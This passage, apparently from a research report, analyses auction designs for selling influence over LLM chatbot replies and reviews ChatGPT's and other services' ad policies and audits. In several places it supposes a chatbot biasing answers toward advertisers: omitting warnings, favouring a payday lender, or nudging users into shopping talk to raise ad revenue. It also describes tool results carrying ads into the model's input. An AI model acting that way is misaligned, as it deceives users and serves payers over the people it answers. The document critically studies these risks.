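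Everything so far assumes that the platform runs the auction it announced. Incentive compatibility gives advertisers a reason to be honest but doesn't give the platform one. Akbarpour and Li study this problem in *Credible Auctions* (2020). Suppose a bidder wins a second-price auction with a bid of $100 and is billed $99. The bidder can't tell whether the runner-up bid $99 or the auctioneer invented the figure. The paper cites a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. It also quotes a trade newsletter's report that online ad auctioneers raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

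"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" calls an auction credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules, even when it could break them without any single bidder noticing. The paper proves that an auction designed to maximise revenue can't be credible, truthful and finished in one round of sealed bids, at least under standard assumptions and when only winners pay. The second-price auction isn't credible. A first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bids, is credible but not truthful. An ascending auction, in which bidders stay in as the price rises, is both truthful and credible, because an auctioneer that invents bids risks driving the real bidders away. But it takes several rounds, and some online ad auctions have only milliseconds.

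Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that even the revenue-maximising first-price auction stops being credible when the seller has private information about its own costs. A chatbot company is likely to have such information, because it knows better than any advertiser how many users an ad drives away.

These results concern cheating that hurts bidders, but when the answer is for sale, the platform can also break its rule in a way that bidders would welcome. Suppose it announces a β of 1 and secretly uses 0.5. In the flight example, the chance that the chatbot recommends Flight B rises from 65% to 93%, and the platform's income rises from 47 to 63 cents per reply. The airline pays more but gets so many more recommendations that its gain, compared with a chatbot without ads, rises from 42 to 83 cents. The airline might work out from its bills that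 β had changed, but it would have no reason to complain.

The user has a reason to complain but can't see the bids. An outside auditor could check β only if the platform handed over both the bids and the reference model.

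## Auctions in which bids change the generated text

The tilting formula gives every possible reply a new probability, but a language model can write too many replies for a platform to list. A practical auction has to work on something smaller, such as the next word, the next sentence or a few finished replies. Researchers have proposed auctions of all three kinds since 2023. The designs preserve different amounts of the no-ad answer, and only some of the experiments would show whether the answer got worse.

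### Bidding for the next word

In the auction that Dütting and colleagues designed, each advertiser supplies its own language model, which writes the ad the advertiser would like. The platform merges these models one token at a time. If two advertisers bid b₁ and b₂, and their models give a token the probabilities p₁ and p₂, its probability in the merged text is

q = ( b₁ · p₁ + b₂ · p₂ ) / ( b₁ + b₂ )

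Suppose an airline's model starts its ad with "Fly" 90% of the time and a hotel's model does so 10% of the time, and both otherwise start with "Stay". If the airline bids 3 and the hotel bids 1, the merged ad starts with "Fly" 70% of the time. The platform draws a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process using both models' probabilities for the next word. In the paper's demonstration, as the ratio of the bids changed, the text shifted smoothly from an ad for one advertiser to a joint ad, and then to an ad for the other.

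The payment adapts the second-price rule. The platform makes a random draw and calculates the lowest airline bid that would turn that draw into "Fly". The airline bid 3, so if the minimum is 1, it gets its word and pays 1. If the minimum is 7, the ad starts with "Stay" and the airline pays nothing. It also pays nothing if the draw would have given "Fly" without any bid. Averaged over all draws, the airline pays 0.51 for this word.

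Because advertisers never put a value on any text, the design assumes very little about what they want. The paper assumes that an advertiser whose model splits two words 60–40 prefers a 70–30 split to an 80–20 one, but not that it prefers 50–50 to 80–20. Even this weak assumption rules out some ways of merging the advertisers' probabilities, such as averaging their logarithms. In the paper's example, two advertisers each want a certain word half the time and disagree about the others, and with equal bids this method makes the word appear 56% of the time. An advertiser that raises its bid from almost nothing to match its rival's therefore moves the word from about 50%, which it wanted, to 56%.

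The merging rule is meant for ad space and doesn't protect users. If a platform used it for the answer itself, the text would depend only on the ratio of the bids. Bids of 3 cents and 1 cent would produce the same text as bids of $3 and $1, and a lone bidder's model would determine the whole answer. The platform could prevent both by including its own ad-free model with a fixed weight. If advertisers bid $3 and $1 and the platform's model had the weight of a $4 bid, that model would get half the weight in each word's probability.

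Soumalias and colleagues raise three objections. An advertiser might pay for every word of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for the next word, which should have been its name. Its bill also grows with the length of the text. And an advertiser could gain by submitting a model that misrepresents its wishes, which the design assumes won't happen. Dütting and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that language models are too opaque for anyone to manipulate them usefully in this way. That was a reasonable view of single words in 2023, but it is a weak basis for a market in which companies would have money at stake.

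### One ad for each passage

*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) describes auctions for larger pieces of text. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents related to a question and gives them to the model to write from. In the paper's segment auction, the documents are ads. Each segment, such as a sentence, has its own auction, and an ad's chance of winning is proportional to its bid multiplied by its relevance. The model then writes a sentence that continues the answer and advertises the winner.

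The segment auction protects the answer only through relevance, and it requires every segment to carry an ad. Han and Dai, who tested this auction against their own design, print a three-sentence reply to the question about visiting Hawaii. The first sentence contains all the travel advice and also recommends a restaurant app. The second is the NovaSkin ad, and the third advertises an airline.

In the version with one ad per segment, a higher bid always raises an ad's chance of being selected, so by Myerson's result there is a payment rule that makes truthful bidding optimal for advertisers. Han and Dai point out that a variant with several ads in one segment has no such guarantee. This variant also requires the platform to fix the number of ads in advance.

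### Ad-free text as a competitor

Han and Dai's own design lets ad-free text compete with ads for each sentence. In their experiments, a language model writes this text as a short, neutral summary in the style of an encyclopedia. The auction first applies the reserve price, r = f(q₀) / q, where q is the ad's relevance, q₀ is the ad-free text's relevance, and f(q₀) is the ad-free text's value. In the Hawaii test, f(q₀) = 2 · q₀^0.8. Ads that meet the reserve price then compete with the ad-free text under a version of the tilting formula, with relevance as the starting probability.

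Putting the figures for the first sentence into both designs' formulas gives these chances:

| Source | Bid | Relevance | Chance in the segment auction | Reserve | Chance in Han and Dai's auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay (holiday rentals) | 3 | 0.67 | 30% | 2.5 | 35% |
| SunWing (airline) | 3 | 0.62 | 28% | 2.7 | 30% |
| WanderBite (restaurant app) | 2 | 0.61 | 18% | 2.7 | excluded |
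| GridPower (phone charger) | 1 | 0.59 | 9% | 2.8 | excluded |
| NovaSkin (skincare) | 2 | 0.49 | 15% | 3.4 | excluded |
| Ad-free text | – | 0.80 | 0% | – | 35% |

The auction selects the ad-free text for about a third of the sentences instead of none. Raising the quality weight hardly increases that share, because the penalty measures distance from a mixture in which the surviving ads already have 62% of the probability. The ad-free text has the other 38%, its share of the relevance scores, and its chance of selection never exceeds that. Even the strictest setting therefore leaves ads in most sentences. In this design, only the reserve price can bring back the no-ad answer.

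Han and Dai ran each of four test cases 100 times. In the Hawaii case, their auction earned 1.64 per ad, compared with 1.13 in the segment auction, and its replies were more similar to ad-free ones. But it showed fewer ads, so its revenue per reply (revenue per ad times the average number of ads) was only slightly higher, at about 3.5 compared with 3.4. In the other two variants it earned less per reply than the segment auction, 2.7 compared with 3.2 when ads never repeat and 2.1 compared with 2.6 when several ads are picked at once. In those two variants, the better replies seem to have cost the platform about a sixth of its revenue.

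The reserve can also exclude the most relevant ad. In another of their test cases, a user asks for books like *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An online bookshop has by far the most relevant ad, but it bids only 1 against a reserve of about 1.8 and is excluded. A bulk retailer and a coffee chain each bid 3, above their reserves of about 2.4 and 2.5, and qualify. One of the replies recommends reading the novels with "a soothing cup from EspressoEdge".

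A coffee ad in a book list is only silly. The same arithmetic can let in something worse. Suppose a user asks how to get $500 before payday, the ad-free text is again worth 1.67, and four companies bid for each click:

| Ad | Relevance | Reserve | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday lender with very high interest | 0.75 | $2.23 | $8 | admitted |
| Non-profit debt adviser | 0.75 | $2.23 | $1 | excluded |
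| Budgeting app | 0.60 | $2.79 | $2 | excluded |
| Running shoes | 0.30 | $5.58 | $4 | excluded |

The reserve excludes the shoe ad, as intended, but it also removes the two ads most likely to help. The lender then wins each sentence with a probability of 94% and pays about $3.31 a click. It can afford to bid $8 because its loans cost borrowers so much, and the formula does not account for the harm to borrowers. Valuing the ad-free text more highly would not solve the problem, because the platform would have to raise that value above 6 to exclude the lender, and the other three ads would be excluded first.

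### Choosing among finished replies

MOSAIC, the auction that Soumalias and colleagues designed, avoids selling pieces of a sentence. It works in three steps:

1. The platform generates a batch of candidate replies, using a model that has read a short description of each advertiser.
2. Each advertiser reports what every candidate is worth to it.
3. The platform draws one candidate at random, giving each a weight of exp(total value/β) multiplied by a correction.

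The correction is the candidate's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Suppose the reference model would name MusicMastery in 1% of replies, while the model given the description names it in half. A candidate that mentions MusicMastery gets a correction of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and one that doesn't gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the batch contains one of each and nobody bids, the reply without the mention is 99 times as likely to reach the user. With β at 1, MusicMastery would have to value the mention at $4.60 for the two replies to be equally likely to reach the user.

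This works only if the batch contains some replies that name the advertiser and some that don't. If the model that has read the descriptions names MusicMastery 95% of the time, all the candidates will name it in 81% of batches of four and 36% of batches of 20. In those cases, the user reads about MusicMastery regardless of the bids. The paper proves that the auction converges to the ideal distribution as the batch grows without limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee that result for a batch of 20.

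The experiments suggest that small batches of candidate replies can still come close to the ideal distribution. Soumalias and colleagues ran 50 questions 25 times each, with two advertisers per question and the open model Llama 2. With 20 candidates, the replies were almost as probable under the ideal distribution as their benchmark. Four candidates from a model that had read the descriptions did better than 20 from a model that had not, and took about as much computing as five ordinary replies.

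Unlike VCG, the payment rule keeps honest reporting optimal for a batch of any size. Soumalias and colleagues also add a charge that leaves an advertiser with no gain if it doesn't care which candidate wins. Without the charge, companies unrelated to the question could profit by joining, which would discourage relevant ones. With the charge, the correlation between the value an advertiser gets from the replies and its gain after payment rose from 0.4 to 0.8.

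The experiments are much less informative about users, because of how they define an advertiser's value. They take it to be ln(P₁/Q), where Q is a reply's probability under the reference model and P₁ its probability under the same model with an instruction to advertise. The experiments set β to 1, so with a single advertiser the tilting formula would become

Q · exp( ln( P₁ / Q ) ) = P₁

With one advertiser, the no-ad answer cancels out, and the ideal reply is whatever the advertiser's model would have written. With two, as in the experiments, the result is proportional to P₁ · P₂ / Q, so for given values of P₁ and P₂, the more the reference model favours a reply, the less likely that reply becomes. Under this definition of value, the reference model has a positive influence only if β exceeds the number of advertisers. The replies still make sense because both advertisers' models are Llama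 2 with an extra instruction. But the results mainly show how fast the auction converges and how much it earns, and give little evidence of how well the penalty protects an answer.

Several other designs start from finished text or change the model. Mordo and colleagues proposed sponsored question answering in 2024. As Dütting and colleagues describe it, the platform combines an ordinary answer with an ad, and advertisers bid on the combined answers. LLM-Auction works through the model's training, and "neuron auctions" work through its internal activity.

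### Mixing advertisers as the reply unfolds

The Latent Advertiser Mixture Auction (LAMA), which Liu and colleagues published in 2026, again works word by word, but at the end it sells only a link from the winner's name in the reply. Each advertiser has its own version of the reference model, adjusted to favour replies in which the link would be worth more to that advertiser. The platform starts with a probability that each advertiser will win. For every word, it draws an advertiser according to these probabilities and uses that advertiser's version to generate the word.

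The word then changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose the car-pricing sites Kelley Blue Book and Edmunds each have a 50% chance of winning, and the next word is "Kelley". If that word had a 40% probability in Kelley Blue Book's version and 1% in Edmunds' version, Kelley Blue Book's chance of winning rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.01), or about 98%. When the reply is complete, the platform draws the winner from the final probabilities. Only the winner pays, so no advertiser pays for part of a sentence that ends up not naming it.

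Liu and colleagues prove that an advertiser does best by reporting its value honestly at every word, whatever the other advertisers do. An advertiser can't wait for a promising sentence and then change the value it reports, because the platform records earlier reports and rejects later ones that are inconsistent with them. In practice, advertisers wouldn't report values themselves. The platform would train a model to estimate their values from user feedback and would bid for them. In the experiments, these estimates were off by about 8% on average. The proof assumes exact values, so advertisers would have to trust the platform's estimates as well as its accounting.

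The resulting probability of a reply y is proportional to

Q(y) · Σ exp( vᵢ(y) / β )

where vᵢ(y) is what the link would be worth to advertiser i in that reply. MOSAIC adds up the values before taking the exponential, and this makes a large difference for replies that please several advertisers. Suppose β is 1 and a reply is worth $2 to each of two advertisers. MOSAIC makes it 55 times as likely, compared with a reply that is worth nothing to either, and LAMA makes it 7 times as likely. MOSAIC therefore pushes much harder towards replies that name everyone.

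LAMA also preserves more of the advice that no advertiser pays for. When both laptop sellers bid $2, the ordinary tilting formula cuts the chance of "buy nothing" from 50% to 12%, while LAMA cuts it to 19%. That is still a loss of more than half, so the improvement helps users who should keep their old laptops only slightly.

The paper's efficiency guarantee shouldn't reassure them either, because it is tightest when the answer has the least protection. LAMA comes within β · ln(n) of the best possible welfare, where n is the number of advertisers, so the gap shrinks to zero as β does. Welfare here means the advertisers' value minus β times the KL divergence. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears, and the reply that maximizes welfare is the one that some advertiser values most.

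For the experiments, Liu and colleagues used 1,239 real search queries about exercise, holidays and cars, with three advertisers for each topic. A separate model predicted what each reply would be worth to the advertisers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Revenue | Winner's value | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply, link auctioned afterwards | 0.29 | 0.36 | 53.9 |
| Ad edited into an ordinary reply | 0.25 | 0.40 | 66.5 |
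| MOSAIC | 0.53 | 0.56 | 60.4 |
| Best of the advertisers' own preferred replies | 0.75 | 0.83 | 65.6 |
| LAMA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 66.5 |

LAMA earned the most. Replies took 3.5 to 4 times as long to generate as ordinary ones. When the researchers varied one advertiser's bid, that advertiser's net gain was highest when it bid its true value, for all three topics.

The sample replies are more troubling than the scores. Asked for the best beach holidays, the reference model suggested the Maldives, Bali and the Caribbean. LAMA's reply suggested the same three places but said that Expedia "highlights" them, though nothing in the reference model's answer came from Expedia. Tripadvisor won the link and paid, so Expedia got its endorsement free, and the mention had no link to suggest that it was advertising. The proof assumes that an advertiser gets nothing from a reply unless it wins the link, but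 Expedia probably benefited from this one.

### What the quality measures would catch

The auction designers had sensible reasons for their measures of quality. Soumalias and colleagues borrowed their penalty from chatbot training. They treated closeness to the reference model as a proxy for usefulness because search engines make a similar trade-off between ads and unpaid results, and because this measure gives a formula they can solve. Han and Dai measured how similar each reply was to ad-free ones because Hajiaghayi and colleagues had done so and the field had no standard test. Liu and colleagues thought KL divergence alone didn't capture what users experience, so they added a scoring scheme from the GEM-Bench benchmark.

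The platform could check all three measures by changing one thing in an otherwise identical reply, such as swapping the recommended product or leaving out a drawback.

Measuring similarity to the ad-free reply would probably miss both problems. Han and Dai use software to score how close each reply is in meaning to ten ad-free replies, then average the scores. Each of their ten ad-free replies to the question about *To Kill a Mockingbird* recommends three books, and together they recommend six different ones. *The Help* appears in eight replies and *A Lesson Before Dying* in only one. Suppose a publisher paid to have *A Lesson Before Dying* recommended every time. Each reply could then be identical to one the model had written without ads, so its score would not show the effect of the payment. A reply about flights would also remain very similar to the original if it lost one clause about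 a long layover.

KL divergence over whole replies does register changes in frequency. Raising that novel from one reply in ten to every reply would score ln(10), or 2.30, whether the book is excellent or terrible. For omissions, the score depends on how reliably the model mentions the drawback without ads:

| Share of no-ad replies that mention the drawback | KL divergence if no reply mentions it |
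|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.11 |

With β at 1, the penalty for suppressing a warning that the model gives one time in ten is only 11 cents. The warnings that a model often omits are the cheapest to remove, even if they matter most to the few people who would have read them.

The KL figures that Han and Dai report can't be used even for this, because they compare only the chances of the competing sources, not the text. In one test case, 11 advertisers all bid 1. Equal bids leave the ads' relative chances unchanged, so the segment auction scored zero, the best possible result, even though it put three ads into every three-sentence reply.

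The GEM-Bench score has a different fault. It combines the answer's relevance, informativeness and fluency with the ad's naturalness, accuracy and intrusiveness. In Liu and colleagues' results, ordinary replies scored about 53 and replies with ads up to 66.5, probably because replies without ads get few points for ad quality. A higher score doesn't show that the ads left the answer unharmed. The score may also reward ads for blending in, which makes them harder for users to notice. And a rater who reads only "Book Flight B", with accurate details, has no reason to mark it down unless they know about Flight A.

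Comparing many replies with and without bids would reveal both changes, and three sample replies to the query "used cars" hint at what such a comparison might find. With honest bids, Liu and colleagues' auction produced a reply that named both Kelley Blue Book and Edmunds. When Kelley Blue Book bid 0.2 less, only Edmunds appeared, and when it bid 0.2 more, only Kelley Blue Book did. All three replies opened with almost the same sentence about the same three cars. The reply without Edmunds also left out the suggestion to look up repair costs and owner reviews. One reply at each bid is little evidence of how often such changes occur, but each would have read as fluent, relevant and apparently complete advice.

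### The designs compared

| Design | What a bid changes | Payment | Protection for the answer | What is proved | Quality measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token auction | The advertiser's share of each word | Lowest bid that would have produced the word | None; meant for ad space | Higher bids bring the text closer to the advertiser's wishes | None for users |
| Segment auction | Which ad the next passage carries | Truthful price possible with one ad per passage | Relevance of the ad | No truthfulness guarantee with several ads per passage | Similarity to no-ad replies |
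| Han and Dai's auction | Whether an ad qualifies, and how often it beats the ad-free text | Per click, never below the reserve | Reserve price, plus a penalty measured from a mixture that includes ads | Truthful and individually rational | Similarity to no-ad replies |
| MOSAIC | Which candidate reply the user gets | Depends on how the advertiser's reports change the odds | KL penalty | Truthful for any batch; ideal distribution only in the limit | Closeness to the reference model |
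| LAMA | Each word, and who gets the link | Only the winner pays | KL penalty | Truthful at every word; welfare within β · ln(n) of the best | GEM-Bench score |

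## Ads placed beside or after a finished answer

A platform can let the model finish an answer and only then use advertisers' bids to decide which ad appears and where, rather than auctioning the wording of the answer. OpenAI says ChatGPT's ads work this way, and researchers have proposed versions that put the ad inside the text. The designs differ in how much of the finished answer they leave unchanged.

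### Ads in the gaps

In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model writes an ordinary answer, and an auction then places ready-made ads between passages. The answer keeps all its original sentences in the same order. The platform can label each ad because it knows exactly where the ad starts and ends. It can also check ads for false claims beforehand, because advertisers typically run the same ad for weeks.

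Advertisers don't bid on individual conversations. They bid on broad categories called genres, such as hotels or airlines, and the platform estimates how well each gap suits each genre:

value of a gap ≈ Σ (advertiser's value for the genre) × (chance that the genre fits the gap)

Suppose an answer about visiting New York has a paragraph on transport and another on hotels, with an ad slot after each. An airline values a view at 50 cents if the reader is thinking about flights and 10 cents if the reader is thinking about hotels. After the transport paragraph, there is a 70% chance that the reader is thinking about flights and a 10% chance that the reader is thinking about hotels, so the slot is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 36 cents to the airline. After the hotel paragraph, the chances are 10% and 80%, so the slot is worth 13 cents.

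The auction charges VCG payments, but honest bidding is only approximately the best strategy because advertisers bid on broad genres. A budget airline has to make the same bid for "airlines" whether the text is about business class or a cheap family holiday. Narrower genres reduce the error. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps, a laptop computed the result in about 1.25 seconds.

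Like the auctions over wording, this one maximises value to advertisers and the platform without accounting for the user's loss. That matters less here because bids can't change the answer. Even if the airline behind Flight B bid $1,000, the answer would still recommend Flight A. The platform doesn't need a quality weight or an estimate of how much a biased answer would harm the user.

Users may dislike the ads anyway. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, and 65% called ads in chatbot replies unacceptable, while 4% called them acceptable. The most common worry was hidden influence, and clear labels might ease that worry.

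### Rearranging or rewriting the answer

In *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content*, Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2025) also place ads between passages, but they let the platform choose the order of the passages and tell the language model to write the final text in that order. In one of their two models of user behaviour, people read from top to bottom and stop when they click an ad, so the order affects how much the ads are worth.

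For example, an answer about getting to the airport has one passage on taxis and one on trains, each with an ad. A taxi firm values a click at $4, and 10% of readers would click its ad. A rail company values a click at $1, and 20% would click. With taxis first, the ads are worth 0.1 × $4 + 0.9 × 0.2 × $1 = 58 cents per reader. With trains first, they are worth 0.2 × $1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × $4 = 52 cents. The passage whose ad has the higher value per click always goes first, whatever the click rates, so the taxi passage comes first even if most travellers would be better off on the train. In the other model, readers consider all the ads at once and the order makes no difference.

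PILA, a system from Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PILA*, leaves the original model untouched but not its answer. The chatbot writes an ad-free draft, and a second, smaller model rewrites it to include an ad, with tags around the sponsored part. The platform can also turn up the ad's intensity using

log P(new) = log P(rewriter) + ρ · log( P(rewriter) / P(untrained) )

where P(untrained) comes from the smaller model before it learned to insert ads. If the trained rewriter would use a promotional word 30% of the time and the untrained one 10% of the time, setting ρ to 1 raises the chance to 62%.

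A platform could check whether PILA changed an answer by removing the tagged part of the reply and comparing the rest with the draft. Zhang and colleagues instead had another model score the replies from 1 to 5. On travel questions, the larger version of PILA averaged 3.4 for relevance, 3.2 for coherence and 4.0 for the ad's effectiveness. A single model told to include an ad scored 2.1, 2.3 and 3.3. Both sets of replies contain ads, so the comparison shows that PILA inserts ads more skilfully, but it doesn't measure how much worse the replies are than the drafts.

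| Design | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Every sentence, and their order | Which ads appear between passages |
| Balseiro and colleagues | No fixed text | The order of the passages and the wording that fits it |
| PILA | The first model and its draft | Any part of the reply the user reads |
| Box under the answer | The whole answer | Which ad appears in the box |

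### ChatGPT's labelled box

OpenAI announced its plan to test ads on January 16, 2026. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists five principles, including answer independence. On that principle, OpenAI writes, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It adds that answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you" and promises that ads will always be separate and clearly labelled. Another principle puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

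A promise to optimise for helpfulness is broader than a promise that ads won't influence answers. A company could keep ads from influencing any answer and still train its model to keep people chatting about things to buy. That would break the broader promise, but outsiders would find it hard to prove.

OpenAI's ad test began in the United States on February 9 for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans and the plans for businesses and schools had no ads. Free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had interacted with. It gave advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

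At first OpenAI said that if several advertisers were eligible, it would show the most relevant one first. Its current help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance, much like Google's search auction. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, and OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. In summer 2026 it began testing ad boxes that show several advertisers, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. When advertisers compete for several places, as in search ads, a second-price rule may no longer make honest bidding the best strategy.

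ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. By August 31, it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers in over 40 countries (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In October, OpenAI was testing display ads (Bonifacic, *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), published the same month, describes a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several messages and runs the ad auctions.

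OpenAI has tens of thousands of advertisers, so it depends less on any one of them than a newspaper depends on its local carmaker. Until OpenAI opened its ad system to everyone in May, advertisers had to spend at least $200,000, so it depended more on each one.

### Health and money questions

OpenAI has kept ads in labelled boxes, as it promised, but it has repeatedly changed its rules about where they can appear. In January it said ads would not be eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics." In April it added that ads were no longer blocked by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, which compared saved copies of the policy. A spokesperson said such ads would appear only in limited circumstances. *OpenAI Allows Some Health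 & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that by August the rules had changed four times since March.

OpenAI now tells users that approved health and finance companies may advertise, but that it does not place ads near personal health conversations or accept political ads. Its ad policies also treat serious financial hardship, grief and loneliness as signs of personal vulnerability, and it says it tries to keep ads away from such contexts. The reserve price in Han and Dai's auction failed to keep the payday lender away from the user who needs $500. A rule like OpenAI's could do so, but only if the software detects that the user is in trouble.

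Outside data suggest the boundary is loose. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found ads on 28.7% of commercial healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.6% in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search. A question about where to buy a blood pressure monitor isn't necessarily a personal health conversation, so how many healthcare prompts can carry ads depends heavily on how OpenAI defines such a conversation.

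### Other companies' policies

Qiu and Mei compared the companies' official documents as of May 2026:

| Service | Ads | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some countries inside the generated summary | Ads come from Google's existing ad auctions |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer, with an "ad voice" that explains the connection to the conversation | Ads are separate from the answer |
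| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed in the chat | Meta may use chats to personalise ads in its other apps |
| Perplexity | Product listings, but no sponsored ones | Advertisers can't pay to appear in related products |
| Claude | None | Advertisers don't influence answers, and there are no unsolicited product placements |

Google mixes ads with the answer the most, since it can put them inside the summary. Copilot keeps its ads below the answer, but its "ad voice" adds text that leads the user from the conversation to the ad. Meta keeps ads out of the reply and makes money from the conversation elsewhere, so a user who asks about running shoes in the chat may see ads for them on Instagram.

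Under Anthropic's policy, there is no ad box and no advertiser to complain about the answer above it. Some commercial influence remains, because Claude can still read web pages that sellers have written to attract chatbots. Google's Gemini app also had no ads in spring 2026, but Google had not ruled them out, Search Engine Land reported.

### What outsiders have checked

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed audit of ChatGPT's ads, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races, then ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or roughly one ad per 35 conversations, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

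Accounts that represented poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. For each extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of getting an ad were 2% lower. At that rate, if 3% of conversations showed an ad at an income of $50,000, about 1.1% would at $100,000. The researchers could not tell whether advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or differences between the simulated conversations caused the gap. They found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

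They also found that ChatGPT kept its ads clearly separate from the text of the reply, as promised. The audit studied who sees ads (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*), so it doesn't show whether the ads changed any answers.

Two marketing companies measured how often advertisers appear in the answer above their own ad. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, ran 50,006 prompts and found ads on 25.9% of the commercial ones. According to Search Engine Land's report on the study, the answer cited the advertiser as a source only 3.63% of the time and mentioned its brand 4.44% of the time. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) gives a citation figure of 11.53% for Google's AI Mode.

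The low overlap makes it unlikely that ChatGPT routinely recommends whichever brand buys the ad. But it doesn't measure answer bias, because nobody knows how often the same answers would have mentioned those brands without the ads. If that figure were 2%, advertising would have more than doubled it, whereas if it were also 4.44%, advertising would have had no effect. The higher figure for AI Mode is equally hard to interpret. About one in seven ChatGPT ads were unrelated to the topic, and better-matched ads would overlap more even with an unbiased answer.

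Floodlight, a company that sells advertising services, ran 550 shopping prompts on a free ChatGPT account in May and June 2026 and saw no ads on 464 of them. ChatGPT recommended the baby-carrier brand Ergobaby 26 times, though Ergobaby had bought no ads there. The ads under those answers came from L.L. Bean and a sporting goods shop (Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising* (2026)). So a brand could earn recommendations without paying, at least while few brands were advertising. More recent trackers have found ads on most of the prompts they follow. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* reports ads on 77% of prompts, though its prompts come from its clients' marketing work.

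Seer Interactive also made the only comparison over time. Its *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* reports that the visibility of client brands in ChatGPT's answers began to shift on December 1, 2025, and calls this a "smoking gun". The shift is weak evidence that ads affected the answers, because it began more than two months before any advertiser could buy an ad, and because OpenAI changes its models and search tools often, so many things besides ads could have caused it.

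None of these checks compared answers to the same questions with and without ads. An auditor could use OpenAI's own settings to run such a test by opening many free accounts, turning ads off in half of them, and asking all of them the same questions. Detecting a rise in Flight B's chance of being recommended from 20% to 50% would take about 40 replies from each half. Detecting a rise from 20% to 23% would take about 3,000 from each half, which a project that ran 127,000 conversations could easily collect.

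Even that test would miss any influence that affects both halves. If OpenAI had tuned the shared model to please advertisers, the accounts without ads would get the same biased answers. OpenAI has reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but people don't lose trust over a bias they haven't noticed.

### What a separate box leaves open

Platforms can choose ads based on the conversation even if the ads don't affect the answer. OpenAI picks ads using the context of the chat, and Google uses both the user's query and the text of its generated summaries. So a platform can try to earn more from its ads by changing what people talk about, without mentioning any advertiser.

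Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* found ads on 72% of ChatGPT's replies to prompts with phrases such as "where to buy", and on far fewer replies to questions about product quality. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot why their dishwasher smells, and it usually tells them to clean the filter. If it instead ended 200,000 of these conversations by offering to compare new dishwashers, those would become shopping conversations. With ads on 72% of shopping conversations and, say, 10% of the others, the chatbot would show 124,000 more ads.

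In SE Ranking's trial campaign on ChatGPT, users clicked on 1.3% of the ads shown. At $4 a click, each ad shown would earn about 5 cents on average, so the extra ads would bring in about $6,400. That is less than a cent per conversation, but a company that tests new versions of its chatbot by how much they earn would detect the increase. As in the study of distracted drivers, no advertiser would have to ask for the change, and every ad would still appear in its labelled box.

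The pressure to do this grows with the revenue target. At $1 billion a year and a billion weekly users, ChatGPT's ads earn about $1 per user a year, or one $4 click every four years. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Ads Are Now Open to Everyone* gives a target of $100 billion a year for 2030, which it links to OpenAI's fundraising. At the same price and number of users, that would take 25 clicks per user per year. OpenAI could get part of the way with more users and better-matched ads, but it has also said it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT.

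ChatGPT Ads Info's *How do ChatGPT ads work?* recounts a December 2025 report by The Information about internal OpenAI mock-ups in which sponsored content could get priority in replies. OpenAI denied that the mock-ups reflected its plans. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI two days after the ad test began and criticised the ad system in the New York Times.

Ads can get into the model's input through other routes. ChatGPT lets users ask questions about an ad, and later chats can draw on that conversation if the user has left chat history on. Many chatbots also call outside tools, such as a hotel search, through a standard connection called the Model Context Protocol. *Ads for Agents* (2026) confirmed 101,363 addresses that offer such tools and studied the ads some of them include in their results, which the model reads. A model could therefore read a tool maker's ad before writing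 its answer, even if the chatbot company keeps its own ads separate.

### What the law requires platforms to disclose

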